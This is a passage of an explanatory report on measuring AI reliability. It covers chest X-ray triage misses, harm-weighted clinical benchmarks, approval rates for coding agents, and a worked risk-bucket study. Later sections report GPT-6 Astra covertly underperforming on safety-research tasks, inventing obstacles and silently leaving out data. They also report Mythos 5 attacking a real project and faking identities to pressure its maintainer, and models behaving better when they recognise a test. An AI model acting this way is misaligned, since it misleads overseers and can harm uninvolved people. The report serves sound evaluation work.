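Experts also found 121 insignificant misses. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, list what the AI overlooked:

| Clinically significant | Misses | Clinically insignificant | Misses |
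|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of infiltrated or solidified lung | 188 | Healed fractures | 76 |
| Spots that may be a tumour or tuberculosis | 78 | Calcium deposits | 44 |
| Other, such as fluid around the lung | 24 | Enlarged heart | 1 |

Experts judged 71% of the misses they found to be clinically significant. In an earlier Moscow study of AI errors on chest X-rays, *Limitations of using artificial intelligence services to analyze chest x-ray imaging* (2024), the share was less than a quarter. An evaluator cannot assume that an AI's misses will be as mild in a new setting as in the last one. The Moscow grading is coarser than the Danish one because it has only two levels and depends on the type of finding, so a 6-millimetre spot and a large area of pneumonia count the same.

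In *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI product could catch what the first had missed. They gave each of the 411 missed images to a different product. One caught 130 of the 358 images it was given, and the other caught none of its 53.

| | Missed by the first AI | Caught by the second | Still missed |
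|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 290 | 74 (26%) | 216 |
| Clinically insignificant | 121 | 56 (46%) | 65 |
| Total | 411 | 130 (32%) | 281 |

The second reading cut misses by almost a third but serious misses by only a quarter, so the remaining misses were more serious on average. It would also reduce the number of images the system clears, by up to 15–20% according to the researchers.

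Sending patients with signs of an acute respiratory illness straight to a radiologist would have been a simpler change and might have prevented more of the serious misses. When two experienced radiologists reviewed the 411 cases with the patients' records, they found such signs, including crackling sounds in the lungs, in 161 of the 188 patients with missed lung infiltrates. These patients should have had a diagnostic X-ray instead of a screening one. Sending them to a radiologist would have avoided 161 of the 290 significant misses, more than twice as many as the second AI caught. It would also add a rule for entering the low-risk bucket that does not depend on the AI's reading of the image.

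The review's findings also fit Plesner's explanation. In 68% of the significant misses, the patient's history or earlier images contained information that might have helped the AI.

### Where AI may report alone

HealthManagement (2026) describes unsupervised AI reporting as routine in Moscow since May 2024, with normal results going straight into the patient's record. This seems to conflict with Bazhin and colleagues' statement that radiologists also reported the images in their study and that the AI's output did not affect anyone's care.

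The system from the first Danish study is already approved to work alone in Europe. AuntMinnie identifies it as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Sectra, which bought Oxipit in April 2026, says on its *Oxipit* page that in 2022 ChestLink became the first product to get a European Class IIb certificate for reading chest X-rays autonomously.

British hospitals could not use it that way today because UK radiation rules require a human to sign off every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They add that a correct reading can still lead to the wrong advice, since a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. In the United States, the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, but Hall (2026) reports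 that radiologists keep the final approval.

Research on these systems still mostly counts misses. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies and found that the AI caught 97.8% of abnormal images on average. They conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and only two of the studies were prospective. Their pooled figures do not grade the misses by severity. The Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, one of the 11, is an exception. It looked separately at urgent and critical findings and found that the AI remained very sensitive to them while identifying half of the normal images.

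The review's figures for Moscow are also more favorable than the evidence supports. Its figure of 99.9% for the share of abnormal images the AI caught counts every one of the 260,058 images the AI did not clear as abnormal. Many were probably normal, since the developers had tuned the products to flag anything doubtful. Vasilev and colleagues cite rates of disease on chest X-rays from 1% to 20%. If 1% of the Moscow images were abnormal, the 290 significant misses would be 5% of the abnormal images.

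Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the cleared images as an audit. At Moscow's rate, 1,000 cleared images would contain about one clinically significant miss, and a hospital would have to re-read about 54,000 images to find 50. Grading an AI's misses is much easier before it starts to work alone, while radiologists still read every image.

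## Clinical cases scored by harm: what a matching final answer leaves out

Grading a missed finding on an X-ray means judging a single answer, but most medical decisions have more parts. For a patient with chest pain, a doctor has to choose tests, drugs, warnings and a time for the next visit. An AI can name the same illness as the doctor and still leave out an urgent test, and an agreement rate based on the diagnosis will count the case as a match. To catch such failures, some researchers ask experts to grade the harm of doing or leaving out each thing a doctor might do in a case.

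### How specialists rated 4,249 possible actions

*First, do NOHARM* introduced a benchmark in late 2025 that now covers 100 cases in ten specialties. The researchers began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers after reading the chart. Physicians picked 149 candidates and altered details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then had to approve each case and its recommended care. They made small changes or added missing details in 61% of cases, so the standard is a revised expert opinion rather than one specialist's original reply.

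Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic for five days. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 (should not be done) to 9 (should be done). The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity of a mistake:

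| Harm | Leaving out an action rated | Recommending an action rated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Actions rated 4 to 6 have no harm grade, because the physicians were unsure whether the benefit outweighed the risk.

A mistake counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one grade. This rule prevents a single physician from classifying a mistake as severe, but it also downgrades some truly severe mistakes. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe mistake 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

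An AI grader then reads each plan and checks which of the rated actions it contains. The grader agreed with physicians (weighted kappa of 0.80) as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78). These kappas measure agreement on whether a plan contains an action, not on how much harm omitting it would do.

### Why most of the severe errors were omissions

The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Plans from these systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

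Some harmful advice is easy to spot. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. But most of the severe errors are omissions, so a reviewer who looks only for bad advice would miss them.

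For comparison, the researchers scored a plan that recommends nothing at all. It contains no wrong advice, but it could lead to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's plan. A table of error penalties needs to include one for inaction, or an assistant that recommends nothing will get the safest score.

The rates are calculated as if a doctor would follow the AI's plan exactly and add nothing. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might supply without prompting. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the rates provide little evidence about emergencies or simple visits.

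AI judges have trouble checking for omissions unless they are told what to look for. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with content added or altered. They measured how often AI judges scored the flawed copy below the original, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight types of judge, the rate was 79–94% for added or altered content but only 50–63% for removed facts.

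Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two versions caught only 37% of the notes with a missing fact. NOHARM gives its grader a ready-made list of actions, which makes the task much easier. An evaluator who simply asks an AI judge whether a plan is safe should expect it to overlook most omissions.

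### What 101 physicians did with the AI's suggestions

The researchers also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below leading models working alone.

In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan, which may explain this result. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, because each had included useful actions that the other lacked.

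Measuring agreement against the physician's final plan would count these useful suggestions against GPT-5.4. Scoring both plans against a third list avoids this if the list is good. But it also favours long, complete plans, and a busy physician may not write down obvious steps. Correcting the models' scores for length barely changed their ranking, but that does not show whether the comparison with physicians was fair.

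### Right diagnoses with unsafe steps on the way

An AI can make a dangerous decision early in a hospital stay and still reach the right diagnosis. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured how often this happens. They replayed 96 stays in the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital. At admission and after each later day with new results, an AI received only the evidence available by then and had to choose tests and treatment and decide whether to keep the patient in hospital. At the end, it gave a final diagnosis.

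Clinicians graded each decision from 0 (no harm) to 3 (credible risk of death or permanent injury) based on its most harmful part, including any omissions. Grades of 2 and 3 count as potentially unsafe. They separately graded whether the decision was medically defensible, because an unnecessary blood test, for example, may be indefensible without harming anyone.

In the hospital cohort, 78.6% of runs ended in an acceptable diagnosis. Of those, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision before the end, and 11.3% included one with potential for severe harm. In 100 typical runs:

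| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Acceptable final diagnosis | 79 |
| Acceptable diagnosis, with a potentially unsafe decision on the way | 43 |
| Acceptable diagnosis, with a potentially severe decision on the way | 9 |
| Acceptable diagnosis, with no potentially unsafe decision | 35 |

Comparing final diagnoses would capture the 79 but miss the 43. The most common failure was again an omission, such as not giving an anti-clotting drug on the first day.

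Among cases where the AI reached an acceptable diagnosis, 76.2% of American cardiology admissions and 39.6% of shorter teaching cases included an unsafe decision along the way. Part of this difference comes from length, since longer cases involve more decisions. If an AI made a potentially unsafe decision 20% of the time, it would make at least one in 59% of stays with four decisions and 36% of stays with two. Evaluators comparing hospitals or products should therefore also report the rate per decision. In the Chinese cohort, this rate rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last decision before discharge.

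The pooled figures also mix strong and weak systems. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, and 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. Chen and colleagues did not grade the decisions of the doctors who treated these patients, so nobody knows whether that is worse than ordinary care. The clinicians who graded the decisions also knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make a reasonable earlier choice look careless. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but this is hard to do.

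Correcting an AI's first error did not always make the rest of the stay safe. In 150 such cases, Chen and colleagues let the same AI continue after different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after the first error | Error gone at the next decision | New potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explanation with the right action | 73.6% | 30.2% |

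Rejecting an AI's decision achieves almost nothing unless the reviewer also explains the error, which usually gets it fixed. The reviewer then has to keep checking, because the AI may keep applying the correction after the patient's condition has changed. An organisation that records the corrected decision as a success and stops checking will miss these later problems.

### How 300 runs represented 1,289

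The AI systems produced 1,289 runs across the three sets of cases, too many for clinicians to grade. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge grade every decision, then sorted the runs by whether the judge had accepted the final diagnosis, found an indefensible decision or found a potentially unsafe one. They drew 300 complete runs for clinicians to grade, choosing runs with flagged decisions at about twice the rate of the others, and used sampling weights to correct for the uneven draw.

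Suppose, with invented results, that the judge flagged 400 of the 575 hospital runs and cleared 175. A sample of 120 would then contain 98 flagged runs, with a weight of about 4.1 each, and 22 cleared runs, with a weight of about 8 each. If clinicians found unsafe decisions in 49 of the flagged runs and two of the cleared ones, the raw rate would be 42.5%, but the weighted rate would be 37.5%. The two cleared runs would represent about 16 unsafe runs that the judge had cleared, which clinicians would miss if they read only flagged runs.

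Using the AI judge only to choose the sample was wise, because its grades would have made the systems look about twice as dangerous per decision. The judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, and the clinicians lowered 71% of its severe ratings.

Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds graded the sample in groups of three. If the same three people had graded every run from one hospital, a strict trio could have made that hospital's cases look more dangerous. The researchers therefore split the runs into six batches and formed ten trios for each, never using the same trio twice. Every annotator worked in three trios per batch.

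The reference grade was the median of the three grades, except when the annotators disagreed widely. For example, the median of 0, 1 and 3 is 1, so using it would discard one annotator's warning that the patient might die. One of three senior physicians therefore decided each case in which the harm grades were two or more levels apart, the annotators split between acceptable and unacceptable, or an annotator disputed a critical decision. These cases made up 23% of decisions.

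The senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions, which tests whether the rule for finding disputes missed any. They moved about two of these 106 decisions (2%) across the threshold for an unsafe or unacceptable decision. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The senior physicians also saw the annotators' grades and reasons before deciding, which may have influenced their judgment. All three are among the paper's authors.

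### Do clinicians agree on what is severe?

Harm grades are often unreliable, even from experts. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked three radiology doctors to grade the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions by the harm they could do. Their agreement was barely better than chance. The table lists it alongside figures from Chen and colleagues and from Fox and colleagues, all of them kappa or closely related statistics.

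| Who graded | What they graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators per decision | Harm of decisions in hospital stays | 0.23 |
| Ten annotators | Whether each of 50 AI errors could do moderate or severe harm | 0.16 |
| Three radiology doctors | Harm of wrong answers | 0.02 |
| Two AI models without written rules | Importance of details in a consultation | 0.18 |
| Two AI models with written rules | Importance of details in a consultation | 0.66 |

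A rare grade can lower kappa, but that cannot explain the low kappa in the radiology result, where 28% of the grades were low, 42% moderate and 31% high.

NOHARM reports much better agreement, with 95.5% of ratings on clearly good or bad actions falling within a three-point range. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 fall within that range, even though they mean that not taking the action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm, with weights of 1, 8 and 24. The figure therefore shows that specialists agree on what to do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree on how harmful it would be not to do it.

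Written rules probably help a lot, but they may not account for the whole rise from 0.18 to 0.66, because the two AI comparisons used different pairs of models and different details. People can also apply the rules fairly consistently. In the companion study *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a physician grade 20 of the benchmark's facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician gave the same grade as the models to 14 of them and was never more than one grade away.

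Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as an error. The companion study audited notes written by three commercial AI products, and had an AI reviewer check the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions, one strict and one lenient. The reviewer confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. An organisation that reports a rate of harmful errors should publish the instructions its reviewers followed, because a change in wording could easily affect the rate more than any difference between two assistants.

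### What an unreliable top grade does to a weighted score

A difference of one grade sounds harmless, but it matters most at the top of the scale, where the weights are largest. Suppose that models grade seven missing facts as critical, and a physician keeps three at that grade and moves the other four down one. If $q$ is the share of top grades that hold up, the average weight these facts should have had is

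$$q\,w_{\text{top}} + (1-q)\,w_{\text{next}}$$

With weights of 24 and 8, that is 3/7 × 24 + 4/7 × 8, or 14.9. Using the models' grades would overstate the harm from these facts by more than 60%. With weights that increase tenfold at each step, such as 100 and 1,000, it would overstate the harm about twofold.

The error can also change which assistant looks safer. Suppose assistant A leaves out two of the seven facts, for a total of 48, and assistant B leaves out five facts from the next grade down, for a total of 40. B looks safer, but if the physician lowers the grade of even one of A's two facts, A's total falls to 32 and A looks safer. The chance that both facts keep their top grade is 3/7 × 2/6, or one in seven, so the original ranking would probably be wrong.

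A fixed discount on the top grade would not solve this, because graders can also grade errors too low. When the physician in the companion study regraded 20 confirmed errors in the commercial products' notes, 16 grades stayed the same and four went up. A weighted score understates the risk when severe errors are given lower grades.

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 add a further uncertainty. The NOHARM researchers searched for weights at which small changes would hardly alter the ranking of models, whereas clinicians chose the weights in the surveys behind the glucose error grids. The NOHARM method is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it gives no reason to think that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

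An evaluator can reduce the effect of misgraded errors by having several experts regrade every error in the most severe grade and a random sample from the grade below. Regrading only the most severe grade would catch errors that were graded too severely but miss those graded too leniently. If the experts still disagree about a case, the evaluator should calculate the score under both grades. A result that changes with one disputed case is not reliable enough to use in deciding whether an assistant may work alone.

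### When 34 models choose the same wrong answer

Experts are expensive and disagree about harm, but the radiology study shows why it is risky to ask several AI models instead and trust any answer they share. Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models 169 questions, first without added evidence and then with a report of relevant evidence from a radiology reference. For each question, every model received the same report.

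| | Question alone | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share that gave the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions where the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions where at least 80% agreed on a wrong answer | 1 | 3 |

The report made the typical model more accurate and greatly increased agreement among the models, but their most common answer was right on four fewer questions. On 11 questions, the models moved toward agreement on a wrong answer. On the worst question, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points, the equivalent of 27 models switching from the correct answer to a wrong one.

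The most common answer among the 34 models was wrong on 20 of the 169 questions (12%). With an average accuracy of 81%, this would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. The models tend to fail on the same questions, perhaps because they were trained on similar material, and a misleading report can push them all toward the same wrong answer. Counting their answers as 34 separate judgments therefore greatly overstates the evidence, just as shared mistakes by an AI and its expert reviewer inflate an agreement rate.

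The harm grades in this study are less informative than they look. The abstract states that 72% of 572 incorrect outputs were of moderate or high severity. But at the reported accuracy, the models must have given more than 1,000 wrong answers in each condition, so the 572 appear to be the wrong options printed in the questions. If so, the 72% describes the mistakes the models could have made, not the ones they made most often. The researchers also analysed severity separately from agreement, so the study does not show whether the wrong answers that models shared were especially dangerous. This would be hard to determine from the grades, because the graders agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.02).

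Agreement among models is still somewhat informative. With the shared report, a median of 97% of models gave the most common answer when it was right, compared with 59% when it was wrong. A split between models is a good reason to send a case to an expert. A second model can also catch some errors, especially if it comes from another company. In NOHARM, having one company's model review another's plan improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own. But an organisation still needs experts to read a random sample of the cases on which all its models agree.

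## AI agents at work: agreement that may not carry over to other tasks or unwatched use

A language model's answer about a patient has no effect until somebody acts on it. An *AI agent* takes actions itself, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. In many products, a person approves or rejects each action first. The share of actions approved resembles an agreement rate, but it is weaker evidence than a clinician's verdict on a case, partly because many approvals involve no judgment.

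### How often people approve without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions.

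When approval is automatic, no expert judges the action. Suppose a careful reviewer would reject 5% of an agent's actions. If 40% of the actions are approved automatically and the company logs them as approved, the approval rate will be 97%, even if users carefully review all the rest.

Users who still get the requests may approve them from habit. A programmer who has clicked "yes" 200 times in a day may not read the next request, whereas a judge who defers to a bail recommendation has at least read it. Users may also approve actions they lack the knowledge to judge, such as running code they cannot read.

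Anthropic interprets the trend more favourably because experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, many of their disagreements appear as interruptions, which an approval rate omits. Users also interrupt for other reasons, such as when Claude is slow or has already helped enough. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. If that share holds for experienced users, they did so in roughly 3% of turns.

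For this reason Anthropic advises regulators against requiring approval of every action, which it expects would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. This advice is reasonable for most programming, where people can test the result and undo mistakes. It is less convincing for emailing a customer, because interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

Approval rates also exclude anything an agent does without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release partly because it could continue a task without asking the user's permission. People could approve every request from such an agent and still object to much of what it did.

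### Eight irreversible actions in 1,000

Anthropic analysed the risk of 998,481 *tool calls* made by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and Anthropic averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Most actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

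A random sample of 1,000 actions would therefore contain about eight irreversible ones. An agent that was wrong on all eight and right on everything else would score 99.2%. If reviewers found no mistakes in the eight, the upper bound on the error rate for irreversible actions would still be 31%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 irreversible actions without a mistake, which would require a random sample of about 37,500 actions. Reviewers would have far fewer actions to check if they picked out the irreversible ones in the log and sampled those directly.

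Irreversible actions are rare, so they can also have little effect on a risk-weighted score. They would make up half of the total only if each had a stakes weight 124 times that of a reversible action.

Averaging the risk scores hides rare dangers in the same way. Sending meeting reminders had an average risk of 1.7, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. A group in which 95% of actions scored 1 and 5% scored 10 would average 1.45 and look safer than the meeting reminders.

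The scores are rough. Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying data. Many of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. Claude also tended to overestimate human involvement, so its estimate that a person was involved in 73% of tool calls is an upper limit. The figure was 67% for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

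Scoring each call separately can also miss harm that arises from a sequence of calls. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the list. Mistakes also add up over a long task, so an evaluator should report the mistake rate per task as well as per call.

### Differences between kinds of work

An agent's record on one kind of work may be a poor predictor of its record on another, even within the same company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

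These are success rates, not agreement rates, but an average can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's breakdown by task shows how much variation the 46% average hides. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings, gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
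|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

A manager who relied on the 46% when handing over serving code would expect almost twice as many successes as the agents achieved on that work. Broader categories hide some of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure. That range is half as wide as the one in the table.

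Utah's prescription pilots pooled drugs with very different risks. Sorting the agents' tasks by risk would still group together tasks with very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run and 79% of those that involved monitoring one, but both kinds would fall in the same risk group because a mistake in either could waste the same expensive computing time. An evaluator therefore needs to check each kind of work within a risk group before handing any of it over.

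The overall rate can also rise without the agent improving. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the table's rates would give an average of 52%. If staff then learned what the agent was good at and made monitoring four-fifths of its work, the average would be 68%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegated may have affected its figures, so such changes may explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%.

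### The same task presented as safety research

Describing the same technical work differently can change an agent's behavior. OpenAI reported this about GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). The company's researchers had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

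IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the test that followed. OpenAI made two versions of each coding task, one presented as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. The code did the same thing in both, and only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation differed. OpenAI then graded the work against a checklist that Astra could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two versions.

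OpenAI recalculated the gap after removing runs in which Astra had refused or expressed doubts:

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose recorded reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose recorded reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

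Open refusals therefore explain little of the gap. The last row suggests that ethical doubt contributed to it but doesn't prove it, because Astra may have expressed doubts mostly on particular tasks. Removing those runs would then leave two sets of tasks that no longer match.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation for its underperformance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's objection that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. For an evaluator, the failure to tell the user matters more than the motive, because reviewers cannot disagree with an omission they don't know about. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning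 out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A reviewer who read only the summary would probably have approved the work, and the approval would have counted as agreement.

Cases where an AI silently withholds help are hard to find by sampling. In employees' everyday use, Astra's recorded reasoning included a decision to do this in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. A sample of 1,000 requests of each kind would contain about two or three safety cases and one capabilities case, too few to tell the rates apart. The true rates may be higher, since Astra also underperformed in test runs where its reasoning included no such decision.

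OpenAI's paired test is a better way to look for the problem, and other organisations can copy it by taking tasks with known answers, changing only the stated purpose and comparing the results. Sorting tasks by technical content would not reveal the difference, because both versions of each task would be in the same category.

### Saying that an attack is harmful, then attacking

An agent's answers about what it should do can also differ from what it does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities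 to pressure its maintainer. The attack did not succeed.

UK AISI published a closer analysis in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing the attack would be harmful. The answer was often yes, yet the model attacked when the researchers let it continue. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

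Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0–13%. A responsible expert would never have attacked, so Mythos 5's actions matched the expert's in only 17%. An evaluator who instead compared answers to the question about harm could have reported much higher agreement.

The 83% comes from replays that started partway through a run that had gone wrong, with the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally available models turned off, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. UK AISI also urged caution in interpreting the original incident, partly because of how it had designed the test.

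The mismatch may arise because the question prompts the model to consider something it does not otherwise consider. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), UK AISI's technical paper, counted how often several models explicitly reasoned about real-world harm in runs where they attacked. The share ranged from 11% to 57%, so every model left harm unmentioned in at least 43% of its attacks.

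That cannot be the whole explanation for Mythos 5, which often justified the attack by concluding that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the software project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. UK AISI found no cases where the model wrongly concluded that a target was real. Ordinary confusion should produce both kinds of mistake, and UK AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning". It adds that a model's written reasoning is not enough to show what drove its actions, and that the analysis covers only cybersecurity tests.

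The finding still matters for other assistants that will soon act on their own. An expert can judge the plan when a medical AI only writes one, but if the AI can also order drugs, the evaluator has to observe which drugs it orders, preferably in a realistic system with invented patients.

### What happens when an AI recognises the test

Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a test. An AI may also recognise a real test and behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

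A sampled error rate applies to other cases only if the AI treats them as it treated the sample. Suppose the AI recognises a share $a$ of the test cases and makes no mistakes on those, but has an error rate of $p$ on all other cases. The measured error rate will be $(1-a)\,p$. If $a$ is 90% and $p$ is 5%, the measured rate is 0.5%. A larger test would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 5% error rate on cases the AI doesn't recognise.

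The upper bound from the $3/n$ rule rises too, to about $3/((1-a)\,n)$. With 300 cases and no errors, the bound is 1% if the AI recognised none of them as tests and about 10% if it recognised 90%, because only 30 cases then show how the AI usually behaves. Evaluators can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may recognise one without mentioning it, so nobody knows $a$ exactly.

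Signs that a model was aware of being evaluated do not prove that it changed its behaviour. UK AISI found that two models refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier ones, but could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected the result. Awareness can also make an AI look worse. Mythos 5 might have attacked less if it had believed its target was real, although the edited summaries do not support this.

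### Reviewing real work without announcing it

An organisation can narrow the gap by reviewing the agent's ordinary work. The organisation records every action and, once the work is finished, draws a random sample from each risk bucket for experts to judge. Because the sample is chosen afterwards, the agent cannot treat the sampled actions differently from the others.

Real use has revealed failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks. When a limited group of staff started using it, it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. Staff also noticed Astra's poor work on safety research before OpenAI had built a test for it.

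Reviewers need a record of what the agent did, because its own report may be wrong. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release, was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

Reviewing an agent's actions later cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted database, so someone should still approve irreversible actions beforehand. At the rate in Anthropic's sample, this would mean about eight approval requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a qualified person to read each one. That person would be less likely to approve out of habit than someone who receives all 1,000. The types of action that need approval should be fixed in advance, for example as all payments, deletions and outgoing messages, so that the agent does not classify its own actions.

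Unannounced review also leaves some uncertainty about what happens after the handover. While people still approve an agent's actions, even its ordinary work is supervised, and it may behave differently once they stop approving them. People may also give it new kinds of tasks as they come to trust it. The organisation therefore has to keep sampling the agent's work after reducing supervision, and to review each new kind of work closely at first, whatever the agent's record on the old ones.

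## A complete worked study across four risk buckets

This section combines the methods from the earlier cases in a single study. Suppose a health service receives 100,000 patient messages in a quarter and wants to know which an AI assistant could answer without a doctor's review. All the numbers are invented.

The service sorts the messages into four buckets using fixed rules based on details such as the drug requested or the symptom mentioned. Utah's experience with flecainide supports sorting by risk rather than by medical speciality, and the auditors' problem with understated invoices is a reason not to let the assistant do the sorting. A panel of doctors then rates how bad it would be to act on particular wrong answers, as in the glucose surveys, and uses those ratings to set the stakes weights at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

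Two assistants are on offer. If doctors could judge every message, the results would be:

| Bucket | Messages | Stakes weight | A disagrees | B disagrees | A's weighted loss | B's weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 1 | 900 (1%) | 2,700 (3%) | 900 | 2,700 |
| Moderate | 9,000 | 10 | 270 (3%) | 270 (3%) | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Serious | 900 | 100 | 72 (8%) | 27 (3%) | 7,200 | 2,700 |
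| Critical | 100 | 1,000 | 20 (20%) | 3 (3%) | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,262 | 3,000 | 30,800 | 11,100 |

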